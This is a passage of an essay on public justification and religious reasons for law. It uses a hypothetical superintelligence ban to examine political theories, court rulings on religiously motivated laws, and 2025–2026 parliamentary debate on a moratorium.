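A legislature could try to get around the optimist by combining the moratorium with the laws on nerve gas and dangerous viruses in a single statute on hazardous research. He might accept the whole statute, because he would rather have it than no control over nerve gas. The moratorium would then become part of an eligible law, although he would have rejected it on its own.

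Lister points out that some people could reasonably reject a ban on smoking in bars if it stood alone, but might accept it as part of a package if the alternative were no smoking laws at all, even on aeroplanes. Legislators could likewise treat a ban on abortion as part of a broad law against murder. Even opponents of the ban might prefer that law to having no law against murder, so a majority could enact it. A religious majority could use the same method to write the theological ban into the criminal code, since the secular citizen would rather live under that code than under none.

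Gaus would limit such packages by considering laws separately unless one strongly affects how the other works. A smoking ban and a corn subsidy have little effect on each other, so citizens should judge each on its merits. The same seems true of laws on superintelligence and nerve gas. Judging these separately would protect citizens from the theological ban, but it would also give the optimist back his veto over the moratorium.

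Lister also considers a stricter rule, under which every increase in coercion needs its own justification. Without the optimist and the technologist, the self-government ban was eligible because the other three citizens all preferred it to no law. Under the stricter rule, they would also have to prefer it to the moratorium, which is less coercive because it can end. The secular citizen does not prefer it, so only the moratorium would remain eligible.

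Gaus rejects this version because he thinks it confuses showing that a law is better than nothing with showing that it is best. Lister replies that this version only applies the demand for justification to each further step. But he also thinks it would make the most libertarian of the reasonable citizens nearly a dictator, since the state could go no further than that person allowed.

### Excluding reasons instead of laws

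Lister, a political theorist at Queen's University in Canada, first set out his objection to Gaus in *Public justification and the limits of state action* (2010). He would apply the test to the reasons for a decision, not directly to the law. If a reason fails, legislators must ignore it, but they may still pass the law on other grounds.

In the case of superintelligence, this would exclude both the believer's claim that God forbids the project and a religious optimist's claim that God commands it. The danger of an accident and the hope of medical cures would both still count as reasons. Citizens could disagree about how to weigh them, and a majority could pass the moratorium over the optimist's objection. A decision not to legislate would have no special status, because it would also have to rest on acceptable reasons. The result is close to Rawls's shared-reasons view.

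Lister defends this approach by appealing to civic friendship, a valuable relationship among citizens who make decisions together for reasons they all recognise. He contrasts it with "an accidental convergence of comprehensive doctrines." A reviewer of his 2013 book, *Public Reason and Political Community*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews uses the appeal to friendship against him, arguing that religious citizens are likely to feel alienated if they must set aside the reasons that move them most. The reviewer also doubts that people act as friends when they coerce someone who has weighed the shared reasons and concluded that the law is worse than no law.

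The optimist might be in that position, since he could study the same evidence as his neighbours, reach a different conclusion and still go to prison for breaking the moratorium. But the worried citizen could ask whether a friend would insist on being free to build something that she has good reason to think might kill her. Both have a complaint based on friendship, and the appeal to friendship does not show that the optimist's should prevail.

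Gaus accepts that his approach limits what governments may do. In his 2010 article he argues that it is compatible with a wide range of liberal economic systems, though not with socialism, and that overall it favours smaller government. He considers this a consequence of taking freedom seriously. The limit may be acceptable if it only prevents a somewhat higher tax rate, but it is a much greater drawback if a single veto could stop the state from averting a catastrophe.

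According to the review, Lister admits that his approach may make paternalistic laws easier to justify, and perhaps make abortion rights harder to justify than they are under Gaus's approach.

Other critics think convergence gives judges too little guidance. If the believer supports the moratorium to postpone an offence to God and the secular citizen supports it to prevent an accident, they may disagree about whether it covers a borderline system. A court could not settle the case by asking what purpose they shared. The model law's official rationale would help only if judges could give it priority over citizens' other reasons for accepting the law.

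Quong also worries about sincerity. Under convergence, a politician can recommend a law to citizens by citing reasons she thinks are bad, as long as those citizens accept them. Defenders of convergence reply that learning how people of another faith reason takes effort, so a politician who makes that effort gives those people some evidence that she is willing to cooperate. This reply is plausible if she is open about her own beliefs.

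### Laborde on reasons that officials can give

In *Liberalism's Religion* (2017), the political theorist Cécile Laborde argues that officials must justify laws with reasons that other citizens can understand and assess, even if those citizens reject them. This standard, which she calls accessibility, is less demanding than requiring shared reasons but more demanding than intelligibility.

Laborde requires only officials to give reasons that people can assess, because officials act in everyone's name. If a minister closes a laboratory for a reason that its owner cannot assess, the owner cannot properly contest a decision that the state claims to make on her behalf too. Citizens who preach or vote speak for themselves, so Laborde leaves them free to use any reasons they like. Habermas also distinguishes citizens from institutions, but he requires officials to give secular reasons. For Laborde,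 a reason with a religious origin can meet the requirement if people can assess it.

Some religious ideas can therefore pass this test. A minister could say that the Sabbath tradition contains a lesson about the need for rest, because people of any faith can compare that lesson with their own experience. She could not justify closing shops by saying that God commanded it at Sinai, since someone who does not accept the revelation's authority cannot judge whether the command is a good reason and can only note that believers think it is.

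An accessibility requirement would admit the official rationales for the safety moratorium and the self-government ban. Unlike convergence, it would not let the optimist veto either law, because a law can rest on accessible reasons that some people find unconvincing. It would exclude the theological ban if the belief that superintelligence offends God came from revelation. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's definition, the requirement also covers reasons for rejecting a law, so a religious optimist could not defeat the moratorium by citing a revealed command to heal.

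The line is less clear for philosophical arguments about God. Suppose a legislator argued from the order of nature that a creator exists, and then from human nature that this creator meant people to be the most intelligent beings on Earth. An atheist could examine every step without accepting any scripture. Eberle denies that citizens must give up laws for which they can find no public reason. He has examined many definitions of accessibility, and critics who agree with him think no definition can exclude most religious arguments while admitting the secular ones liberals use.

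Accessibility is only one of Laborde's requirements for a legitimate state, which she thinks must also treat citizens as equals and leave them free to live by their own convictions. Even if the argument from nature were accessible, Freeman's point about the civic standing of nonbelievers would count against a law that gave that argument as its official rationale, but not against a neutrally worded law.

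### Rejecting public justification

The philosopher David Enoch thinks public reason is a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of his objections is that theorists justify laws to improved versions of people rather than to the real ones. Gaus could remove the optimist's veto by imagining him with enough better information to accept the moratorium. But the real optimist would still reject it, and it would be simpler to tell him that he is wrong. If Gaus leaves the optimist's beliefs mostly as they are, the veto remains.

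Vallier looks for a middle course, in which theorists correct a citizen's ignorance and bad reasoning but keep her recognisably the same person. Quong accepts a high degree of idealisation because he does not think public justification has to resemble actual consent. Both replies are coherent, but Vallier's leaves many vetoes in place, and Quong's gives the actual optimist less reason to feel that the law has been justified to him.

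Enoch also argues that the principle of public justification is self-defeating. If important principles must be acceptable to all reasonable people, this one should be too, yet many thoughtful people reject it. Its defenders can reply that it need not meet its own standard because it only limits coercion and coerces nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply may depend on a controversial preference for inaction. The principle could prevent the state from protecting people against a dangerous project, and those people might well demand a justification for the principle.

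Enoch also responds to defenders of public reason who suspect that a legislator who imposes her own moral view gives herself special authority over other people. He argues that she supports the law because of the facts and values that, as far as she can tell, make it right, not because she believes in it. Likewise, a doctor who recommends a drug relies on the evidence that it works, not on her belief that it does.

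If Enoch is right, legislators cannot dismiss the theological ban merely because reasonable people reject its premise. They have to ask whether the premise is true and whether it justifies prison sentences. An atheist would vote against the ban because she thinks there is no God to offend. A believer might also vote against it because she is unsure what God wants, or because she thinks God prefers people to obey freely. A believer who remained convinced after considering these doubts could support the ban without wronging anyone by how she decided, but she would still wrong the researchers if her belief were false.

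Philosophers known as perfectionists also reject public justification, because they think the state should help people live good lives. They could defend the self-government ban by arguing that people live better when they solve their own problems, a reason that Rawls excludes from fundamental legislation. They would have to show that this is true and that a ban is a sensible way to promote it. Someone whose child could be cured by a superintelligence might think that solving our own problems doesn't justify forgoing the cure.

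### Recent work and artificial intelligence

The field has since divided into two projects, as Vallier and the philosopher Ryan Muldoon described in 2021. In the first, associated with Quong, philosophers try to make liberal ideals such as freedom and fairness consistent with one another. In the second, which Gaus founded, they study how people with very different values might come to accept common rules. In *The Open Society and Its Complexities* (2021), his last book, Gaus conceded that his earlier model would often fail to produce agreement. He used computer models of interacting citizens to explore when people might settle on a rule because others were already following it.

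This may help with rules that people can try out and revise. Different towns can test different smoking laws, and citizens can see the results in neighbouring towns. A rule about superintelligence gives them less chance to learn if the first serious failure is irreversible.

Some philosophers have applied public justification to AI systems themselves. In "Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason" (2018), Reuben Binns argues that organisations that use algorithms to make decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan, should justify those decisions by standards that reasonable people could accept. An applicant should not have to accept a lender's controversial moral views to understand why a refusal was fair.

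Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asks which values AI systems should follow in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020). He thinks designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse, rather than try to find the one true morality and build it into their machines. He considers Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus as one way to find such principles.

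Binns and Gabriel ask how AI systems should behave, not whether anyone may build a superintelligence. Gabriel's proposal nevertheless shares a difficulty with the moratorium. Rawls drew public reason from the political culture of constitutional democracies, and theorists usually count only the citizens of one state as the public. But people in many countries use the same AI systems, and a superintelligence accident in one country could kill people in others, whose rankings the first country's legislature would never have considered.

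## How courts have treated laws with religious backing

Judges have ruled on laws with religious backing, mostly without relying on any theory of public reason. In the United States, they usually decide these cases under the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which forbids any law "respecting an establishment of religion" and binds the states as well as Congress.

### Sunday sales in Maryland

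A Maryland court fined seven employees of a discount department store five dollars each for selling a loose-leaf binder, floor wax, a stapler, staples and a toy submarine on a Sunday. They argued that the state was imposing the Christian Sabbath on them, and there was good evidence for this in its laws. The Sunday rules appeared under the heading "Sabbath Breaking", one section still forbade people to "profane the Lord's day", and the first version, from 1649, was part of "An Act concerning Religion".

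In *McGowan v. Maryland* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of store employees under Maryland's Sunday closing laws. Chief Justice Earl Warren agreed that the laws had religious origins, but he judged them by their present purpose and effect, which he took to be providing a common day of rest. He relied partly on what Maryland now allowed on Sundays. Shops could sell tobacco and sweets, and people in the employees' county could play bingo and slot machines, which legislators trying to keep the day holy would have been unlikely to permit.

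The employees also argued that the state could give everyone one day off in seven and let each person choose the day. Warren replied that families and friends could not then rest together, and that this rule would be much harder to enforce.

In his view, a law does not establish a religion just because it happens to "coincide or harmonize" with religious teaching. The state may punish murder and theft even though the Ten Commandments forbid them. He allowed that the result might differ if challengers could show, from a law's wording, legislative history or effect, that its purpose was to use the state's power to aid religion.

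The Supreme Court of Canada later rejected the idea that a law's purpose can change in this way, and for that reason struck down the Lord's Day Act in 1985. Under Warren's approach, a legislature doesn't have to repeal every old law with religious origins, but it can also keep a religious prohibition for centuries without ever voting on a secular reason for it.

### Evolution in Arkansas

In 1928 Arkansas voters made it a crime to teach, in any state-funded school or university, that mankind "ascended or descended from a lower order of animals". There is no record of a prosecution under the law. In 1965 the Little Rock schools adopted a biology textbook with a chapter on evolution. Susan Epperson, a teacher who had to choose between using the assigned book and obeying the law, went to court.

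In *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Arkansas law against teaching evolution in public schools. The law did not mention the Bible, unlike Tennessee's similar law of 1925, which openly protected the Bible's account of creation. The Court still found that Arkansas had banned the theory for the "sole reason" that it conflicted with one religious group's reading of Genesis. It cited a newspaper advertisement from the campaign for the law that read, "The Bible or atheism, which?" It also observed that nobody had suggested any other justification for the law.

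Arkansas voters enacted the law directly, so they never had to give a legislature a secular reason for it. Habermas's translation rule does not cover laws passed this way, and judges did not ask for a secular reason until forty years later.

Justice Hugo Black agreed that the law was invalid, but only because teachers could not tell whether it forbade them even to mention Darwin. He thought the voters might have wanted only to keep a divisive subject out of the classroom, and that judges could not reliably discover their motives. One advertisement and a few letters to a newspaper are weak evidence of what the electorate wanted. The state's failure to offer any secular reason was better evidence, because judges could assess it without guessing what the voters were thinking.

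### The secular-purpose test

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court combined its earlier rulings into a single test in *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971). To be valid, a law had to have a secular legislative purpose, have a main effect that neither advanced nor inhibited religion, and avoid entangling the government excessively with religion.

The case concerned public money for private schools. Rhode Island paid a 15 per cent salary supplement to some teachers of secular subjects, and all of the roughly 250 who had applied worked in Catholic schools. Pennsylvania reimbursed private schools for teaching subjects such as mathematics and physical education. The judges accepted both states' explanation that they wanted better secular education, so the laws easily met the secular-purpose requirement of the test that is now named after the case. But the judges struck the laws down for excessive entanglement,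 because officials would have had to keep checking that the money did not pay for religious teaching.

It was also easy to meet in *Harris v. McRae* (1980), a case about the Hyde Amendment, which stopped federal health insurance for the poor from paying for most abortions. The challengers, who included pregnant women on low incomes and a Methodist women's organisation, argued that Congress had turned Catholic teaching on abortion into law.

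The U.S. Supreme Court held that the law's overlap with Catholic teaching did not, "without more", make it invalid. The Court thought the restrictions reflected "traditionalist" values as much as the doctrine of any one church, and that Congress had a legitimate interest in protecting potential life. The challengers also argued that some Protestant and Jewish women might have religious reasons for seeking an abortion. The Court did not rule on this argument because none of the women who had sued said she had such reasons.

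The judges compared the Hyde Amendment to laws against stealing, which religions also condemn. But almost every citizen has a reason to want laws against theft, while citizens disagree about whether potential life deserves protection against a pregnant woman's wishes. Philosophers of public reason would consider this difference important. It did not matter in court because the judges asked only whether Congress had a secular purpose, not whether that purpose gave every citizen a sufficient reason to accept the law.

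### Louisiana and the sham purpose

In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana law that forbade public schools to teach evolution unless they also taught "creation science". The legislature had declared that the law's purpose was to protect academic freedom. The Court held that judges should normally accept a legislature's account of its secular purpose, but that the account must be "sincere and not a sham".

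Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, compared the law's stated purpose of protecting academic freedom with what it did. Louisiana teachers were already free to teach any scientific theory, so the law gave them no new freedom and took some away. It also required the state to supply curriculum guides for creation science but not for evolution. Bill Keith, the senator who sponsored the law, had told a hearing that he would prefer schools to teach neither subject, which conflicted with the stated purpose. He had also complained that evolution supported views contrary to his own religious beliefs.

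Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist. He accused the majority of treating Louisiana's legislators as liars after they had held seven hearings and revised the bill substantially. Scalia argued that one sincere secular purpose was enough, and that the Court had struck down only three earlier laws for having none. He also distinguished acting on religious convictions from trying to advance a religion. He wrote that nobody would strike down a law to feed the hungry even if its supporters would not have voted for it without their faith.

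Scalia's distinction is sound, but it is not enough to defend Louisiana's creation-science law. Feeding hungry people helps them whatever the legislators believe. The Louisiana law did not do what its supporters said it was for, so the judges had good reason to look for another explanation. Keith's religious beliefs helped explain the law, but on their own they would have been much weaker evidence of its purpose.

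### The end of the *Lemon* test

Joseph Kennedy, a high school football coach in Bremerton, Washington, lost his job after kneeling in prayer on the field after games. In *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for him by six votes to three, holding that the Constitution protected his prayers as free speech and religious exercise. The majority also said that the Court had "long ago abandoned" the *Lemon* test. Chen observes in an article on the case that all nine justices now agree that the test no longer governs. Judges must instead interpret the Establishment Clause by reference to "historical practices and understandings".

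It is unclear what this means for a law with a religious purpose. The case was about one man's prayers, so the Court did not have to decide whether a legislature may forbid something for religious reasons. The justices also did not overrule *Epperson*, in which the Court examined a law's purpose before the *Lemon* test existed. A challenger could therefore argue that laws needed a secular purpose before the test and still do.

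But history can also support the other side. In his 1961 account of Sunday laws, Warren included a bill to punish "Sabbath Breakers" that James Madison presented to Virginia's legislature in 1785. It set a fine of ten shillings and remained in force while Madison was drafting the First Amendment. A judge guided by the practices of that time could conclude that the founders did not object to every law with a religious aim. Another judge could answer that Madison's generation also knew secular arguments for a day of rest, so the bill does not show that a religious aim was enough to justify a law.

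### Frozen embryos in Alabama

In December 2020 a patient at a hospital in Mobile, Alabama, wandered into a fertility clinic's storage area and picked up several frozen embryos. The cold burned his hand and he dropped them. Three couples sued the clinic under an 1872 law that lets parents claim damages for the wrongful death of a child.

On 16 February 2024 the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine* that the statute at issue covers embryos stored outside the womb. In the main opinion, Justice Jay Mitchell relied on the statute and on earlier decisions applying it to unborn children in the womb, and he found no exception for frozen embryos. Because he argued from legal sources, an atheist can dispute his reading without discussing religion.

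Chief Justice Tom Parker agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion to explain what "sanctity" meant in the state constitution, which voters had amended in 2018 to recognise "the sanctity of unborn life". Drawing on Genesis, Thomas Aquinas and John Calvin, he concluded that every human being bears God's image even before birth, and that people who wrongfully destroy human life incur God's wrath.

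In Parker's defence, a judge has to give some meaning to the words voters put into a constitution, and many of those voters probably did understand "sanctity" religiously. But secular doctors can also speak of the sanctity of life, in a looser sense. By choosing the theological meaning, Parker would have made a theological premise part of the reason a clinic owed damages. Rawls asks judges, more than any other officials, to avoid this. The parents would have won without Parker's opinion, so although it shows how a judge can use theology in public, it does not show that theology decided the case.

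Several clinics suspended IVF treatment within days because they feared being sued. The legislature, which had a large anti-abortion majority, then gave providers and patients immunity from lawsuits and prosecution over the loss of embryos in IVF. Governor Kay Ivey signed the measure on 6 March 2024. It did not say whether a frozen embryo is a child, a question Alabama's courts had already answered. The Warnock committee had likewise dealt with the practical problem without settling the embryo's status. In October 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the clinic's appeal.

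### An abortion law that names God

Missouri's legislators wrote a religious belief into their 2019 abortion law. One section begins, "In recognition that Almighty God is the author of life", and the law states that each human life begins at conception. It also included a ban on nearly all abortions that would take effect if the U.S. Supreme Court withdrew the constitutional right to abortion, which the Court did in June 2022.

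Missouri courts had already considered a religious objection to the claim about conception. In *Doe v. Parson*, the plaintiff complained that the state had made her read "tenets" about when life begins before she could have an abortion. The Missouri Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her case in 2019, following the reasoning of *Harris v. McRae* that a law may coincide with a religious belief.

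The "Almighty God" clause in Missouri's abortion ban gave challengers a stronger case. According to Americans United's *Missouri Abortion Ban Lawsuit*, fourteen members of the clergy from seven denominations sued, saying that their faith led them to support abortion access. They argued that the Missouri constitution requires an absolute separation of church and state. The Daily Citizen's *Lawsuit Claims Missouri's Ban on Abortion Violates Freedom of Religion*, published by the conservative Christian organisation Focus on the Family, countered that the constitution also mentions Almighty God.

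Judge Jason Sengheiser ruled against the clergy in June 2024. As ABC News reported in *Missouri abortion ban wasn't about lawmakers imposing religious beliefs, judge says*, he did not accept that the legislators were trying to impose their religion on everyone in the state. He compared the law's reference to God with similar language in the constitution's preamble and noted that the law's other provisions were not explicitly religious. He also thought a person can believe life begins at conception without holding a religious belief, which is close to Robert George's argument from embryology.

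The comparison with the preamble is the weaker part of this reasoning. Missouri's constitution expresses reverence for God before setting up a government that people of any faith can use, but the abortion law mentions God as a reason for protecting unborn life, and therefore for punishing doctors. The judge argues more persuasively that legislators could have defended the same prohibitions without the reference to God, since courts had long accepted the protection of potential life as a secular purpose.

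The clergy filed a notice of appeal, but by late August 2024 Americans United, which represented them, listed the case as closed. In November voters approved an amendment to the state constitution that protected abortion until a foetus could survive outside the womb, and the legislature later asked voters to reconsider. The main contest over the ban had moved from the courts to the ballot, which did not require anyone to decide what the reference to God meant.

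### Costa Rica's ban on IVF

Costa Rica's constitution makes Catholicism the state religion, but the judges who banned IVF there relied on human rights law, not religious doctrine. A 1995 government decree had allowed married couples to use IVF if doctors fertilised no more than six eggs at a time and transferred all the resulting embryos to the womb. In March 2000 the Constitutional Chamber of the Supreme Court annulled the decree. It held that an embryo is a person with a right to life from conception and that IVF exposed too many embryos to death. It cited the American Convention on Human Rights, which protects life "in general, from the moment of conception".

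Nine couples took their case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets this treaty. In *Artavia Murillo v. Costa Rica*, decided on 28 November 2012, the court ruled that the ban violated their rights to private life, to personal integrity and to found a family. It interpreted "conception" as the moment when an embryo implants in the womb, because an embryo cannot develop further without implanting. It also read the words "in general" as allowing the protection of life to increase gradually during pregnancy. On this view, the ban severely harmed infertile couples while providing very little protection of life, especially since many embryos are lost in natural pregnancies too.

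The judges acknowledged that some people regard a fertilised egg as a complete human life. They said that some versions of this view include metaphysical beliefs about embryos, and that a court which used those beliefs to interpret the right to life would impose them on people who did not share them. Of the rulings discussed here, this comes closest to Rawls's idea of public reason.

It has the same weakness. Judge Eduardo Vio Grossi, the only dissenter, argued that conception means fertilisation. A citizen who agrees with him will feel that the majority replaced one disputed account of the beginning of life with another. Sandel's objection applies even if the majority says it was interpreting a treaty and not deciding when life begins, because the interpretation determined whether the embryos had a right that the state must protect.

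Costa Rica's legislature failed to pass a new law, so President Luis Guillermo Solís authorised IVF by decree in 2015. The Constitutional Chamber annulled this decree as well, ruling that only a statute could regulate IVF. In February 2016 the Inter-American Court ordered that the decree remain in force, and clinics resumed treatment.

### Italy's Law 40

Italy's parliament passed Law 40 in February 2004 with strong support from Catholic politicians in several parties. The law limited fertility treatment to infertile opposite-sex couples. Doctors could create at most three embryos at a time, had to transfer them all to the womb together, and could not normally freeze any. The law also banned research on embryos and the use of donated eggs or sperm.

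Opponents forced a referendum in June 2005 on repealing the law's main restrictions. An Italian referendum of this kind is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part. Cardinal Camillo Ruini, the president of the Italian bishops' conference, urged people to stay at home, and only about a quarter of the electorate voted. Nearly nine in ten of those who voted supported repeal on three of the four questions, but the low turnout kept the law in place. The bishops' tactic was legal, and it was clever because people who didn't vote for other reasons, such as indifference or indecision, also helped defeat repeal. The result is therefore little evidence of how many Italians accepted the case for the law.

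Judges then took much of Law 40 apart over the following decade:

- In 2009 the Italian Constitutional Court removed the three-embryo limit and the duty to transfer all embryos at once, because these rules endangered women's health.
- In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a couple who carried cystic fibrosis. Italy did not let them test their embryos for the disease but would have allowed them to abort a foetus that had it, which the judges found incoherent.
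- In 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down the ban on donated eggs and sperm, and in 2015 it opened embryo testing to fertile couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease.

Parts of the law remain in force. In 2015 the European Court of Human Rights let Italy keep its ban on donating embryos to research, partly because European countries disagree about the question. In May 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court ruled that a child conceived abroad by two women through assisted reproduction may have both as legal mothers from birth, but it also upheld the exclusion of single women from fertility treatment in Italy.

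In these rulings, the judges asked how each restriction affected women, couples and children, and whether it made sense alongside Italy's other laws. The outcome did not depend on whether members of parliament had followed the Church. A devout legislator's restriction could survive if it passed the same tests that an atheist's would have had to pass.

### Two drafts of a superintelligence ban

In all these countries, judges looked mainly at a law's text, its purpose and its effects. They seldom asked what legislators believed about God, and when they did, as in Louisiana, they treated those beliefs as evidence of the law's purpose.

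Suppose the U.S. Congress considers two drafts of a permanent ban on superintelligence, with identical prohibitions and penalties. The first opens with findings by a committee that heard computer scientists testify that such a system could escape human control. The second opens, "In recognition that Almighty God gave human beings dominion over the earth", and gives no other reason.

The first draft would probably survive an Establishment Clause challenge. Under *McGowan* and *Harris*, it would not matter that churches had campaigned for the ban or that it matched their teaching. A company could try the argument that succeeded against Louisiana's law, especially if the sponsors had said at the hearings that they would oppose even a safe superintelligence on religious grounds. It could also argue that a permanent ban is a strange response to a danger that engineers might one day remove. But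 Louisiana's law did nothing for academic freedom, its stated purpose, whereas banning a dangerous machine does reduce the danger. Judges could think the ban too broad and still believe that safety was a real purpose.

If *Epperson* is still good law, the second draft would be more vulnerable, because its text gives only a religious reason. The government's lawyers, unlike Arkansas's, could point to plenty of secular arguments for banning superintelligence. The company would reply that lawyers cannot invent a purpose for Congress after the vote. In the Louisiana case, the Court gave little weight to experts who explained the law only after it was enacted.

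If Congress added a short finding about safety to the second draft, a judge could follow the Missouri ruling and treat the reference to God as merely rhetorical. Even without that finding, a judge who relied on history after *Kennedy* might uphold the ban, because it would not make anyone attend church, pay for clergy or profess a belief. The law is too unsettled to predict the result with confidence.

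Foreign courts might be stricter. Under the reasoning in Canada's Lord's Day case, a purely religious purpose would be enough to invalidate the second draft. The Inter-American Court would object to imposing one group's metaphysical beliefs on everyone. It would also weigh the ban's benefits against the harm to the people it restricted. A company that wants to build superintelligence has a weaker claim than a couple who want a child, but patients who might lose a cure would have a stronger claim.

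### Why a court's approval is not enough

American judges often set a low standard for the reasons behind a law. The department store employees in *McGowan* also complained that Maryland's long list of exemptions was arbitrary. The Court answered that it would uphold such distinctions "if any state of facts reasonably may be conceived to justify" them. A legislature can meet that standard with a reason that none of its members held and that few citizens would find convincing. A court might therefore uphold the law that Rick supports with secular arguments he privately doubts, but he would still fall short of what Rawls asks of him.

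Courts also change their tests. A judge might have struck down the second draft under *Lemon* in 2021 and upheld it under *Kennedy* in 2023, although the state's reason for punishing researchers would have been the same.

Judges can be right to apply low standards, because most judges in federal and constitutional courts are unelected and should hesitate to replace a legislature's judgment with their own. In *Harris* the justices said that elected representatives, not the Court, should decide whether Congress had struck a wise balance between competing interests. If a court upholds a ban on superintelligence for this reason, legislators cannot cite the ruling as proof that the ban is justified, because the judges have left that question to them.

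## Appeals and bills to ban superintelligence, 2025–2026

In 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Religious leaders and secular campaigners had been asking governments for restrictions since 2025. Their proposals differ in what they would forbid, for how long, and why.

### Appeals in 2025

In May 2025 Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, two American evangelical leaders who had advised Donald Trump, sent him an open letter about AI. They wanted the country to move quickly on tools that cure diseases and solve practical problems, but to limit autonomous machines that are smarter than people and that nobody knows how to control. Moore and Rodriguez wrote as people of faith, but an atheist can share the fear they described. Taken literally, their objection would no longer apply if somebody learned to control such machines.

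The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence followed in October and called for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, later quoted the statement in his office's *AI Data Center Moratorium*, a bill to halt the construction of data centres.

The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary for lifting the ban, but not sufficient. Signatories do not promise to support lifting it once the conditions hold, so someone who wants a permanent ban can sign in good conscience. People often describe the ban as lasting until both conditions hold, as Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, did when she told the House of Lords that 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed (Hansard (2026)).

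One signatory was Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. By signing, he accepted a ban for now, but his signature doesn't show whether he would accept superintelligence later or how much his faith influenced his decision. The Statement contains no theological reason for a ban.

### The House of Lords debate

On 29 January 2026 the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked the British government whether it planned to propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He said he was no Luddite, but he worried mainly that people could irreversibly lose control of advanced systems, a possibility the government's own AI Security Institute had raised. He thought companies were racing to build superintelligence because each expected its competitors to do the same. He wanted development to proceed "only in a safe and controllable manner", so his request was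 close to the safety moratorium. He expected some peers to doubt that countries would agree, and pointed to the nuclear treaty of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Ten peers spoke before the minister replied. Five, including Hunt, wanted a moratorium or a prohibition, and five opposed one or doubted that it would work. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, called a moratorium with binding international rules "our only hope". He feared that a small group in control of superintelligence could leave most people politically powerless, which is a reason for a ban even if the machine obeys its owners. He also said that most AI researchers in a 2022 survey put the risk of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, but the survey's organisers reported that 48 per cent of respondents did.

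The Bishop of Hereford was the only speaker to argue from a religious tradition. The Church had celebrated Thomas Aquinas, the medieval theologian, the day before, and the bishop used him to build this argument:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn, understand and think logically. If a machine only did this better than people, in the service of the common good, there would be little to fear.
2. The danger comes from a machine that sets its own goals, because great minds are as capable of vice as of virtue.
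3. People also need wisdom and love to decide well, and love, for Aquinas, means willing the good of another.
4. It is hard to see how an algorithm could capture these qualities.
5. Until developers can build such virtues into machines, and people can shut the machines down safely, a moratorium is the only safe course.

None of these steps depends on God or revelation, so an unbeliever can weigh the whole argument. The remark about great minds, which the bishop credited to Aquinas, comes from Descartes's *Discourse on the Method* (1637), and Aquinas took his definition of love from Aristotle, who lived before Christianity. The bishop also disagrees with the theological ban at his first step, since he does not object to a mind merely because it is greater than the human mind.

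His conditions are more demanding than Hunt's. Engineers can test whether a machine shuts down when told to, but there is no agreed test for whether it loves anyone. A machine might pass if officials looked only at behaviour, but if they required real love, many people would say no machine could ever qualify, and the moratorium would never end. The bishop also observed that love was leading peers to opposite conclusions about assisted dying, which the House was to debate the next day. A loving machine might likewise reach conclusions that many people rejected.

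The sceptics mostly accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous. Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Trump was president. In the meantime, she wanted researchers and companies to tell the government what they were doing. Lord Tarassenko, an independent peer, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. Lord Patel, another independent, thought moratoriums do not work and wanted regulation that left room for advances in medicine and energy.

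Lord Markham, a Conservative, worried that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West restrained itself. This is a serious objection to a one-sided moratorium, but Hunt had asked for an international one. Markham also said that superintelligence would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, a concern that applies to a treaty too. For now, developers of the most capable systems need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. This second objection would be stronger if developers came to need far fewer chips.

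Lord Stevenson of Balmacara, a Labour peer, came closest to objecting in principle. He hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, because inquiry and discovery are "deeply ingrained in the human psyche". This argument is weak by itself, since the law restrains many equally ingrained impulses. It would be stronger as a claim about freedom of research, which is a political value.

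In her reply, the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, said that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models. She never mentioned a moratorium and would not speculate about further legislation. She argued that Britain would be safest if it were competitive in AI. Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had called for a prohibition, had already objected to regulating only how people use AI. He thought that once a system surpasses human intelligence in every domain, regulators can no longer control it.

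### Whether the 14-day rule is a good model

Hunt borrowed one of his arguments from the Conservative peer Baroness Harding, who had brought up the Warnock committee in the House three days earlier. According to Hunt, she was struck that Warnock proposed a 14-day limit when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, settling the moral question before the technology arrived. Two days is too low, because Robert Edwards and his colleagues had grown embryos for about five days by 1971. But nobody could reach 14 days, so Harding was right that the limit came before scientists could break it.

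The peers drew different conclusions from the comparison. Hunt used it to urge Britain to lead on international rules, which he thought might bring a commercial advantage, as he believed regulation had in fertility research. Tarassenko rejected a moratorium but supported Harding's proposal for a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Clement-Jones noted that the Lords' committee on AI had recommended the Warnock approach eight years earlier, and that no government had followed it.

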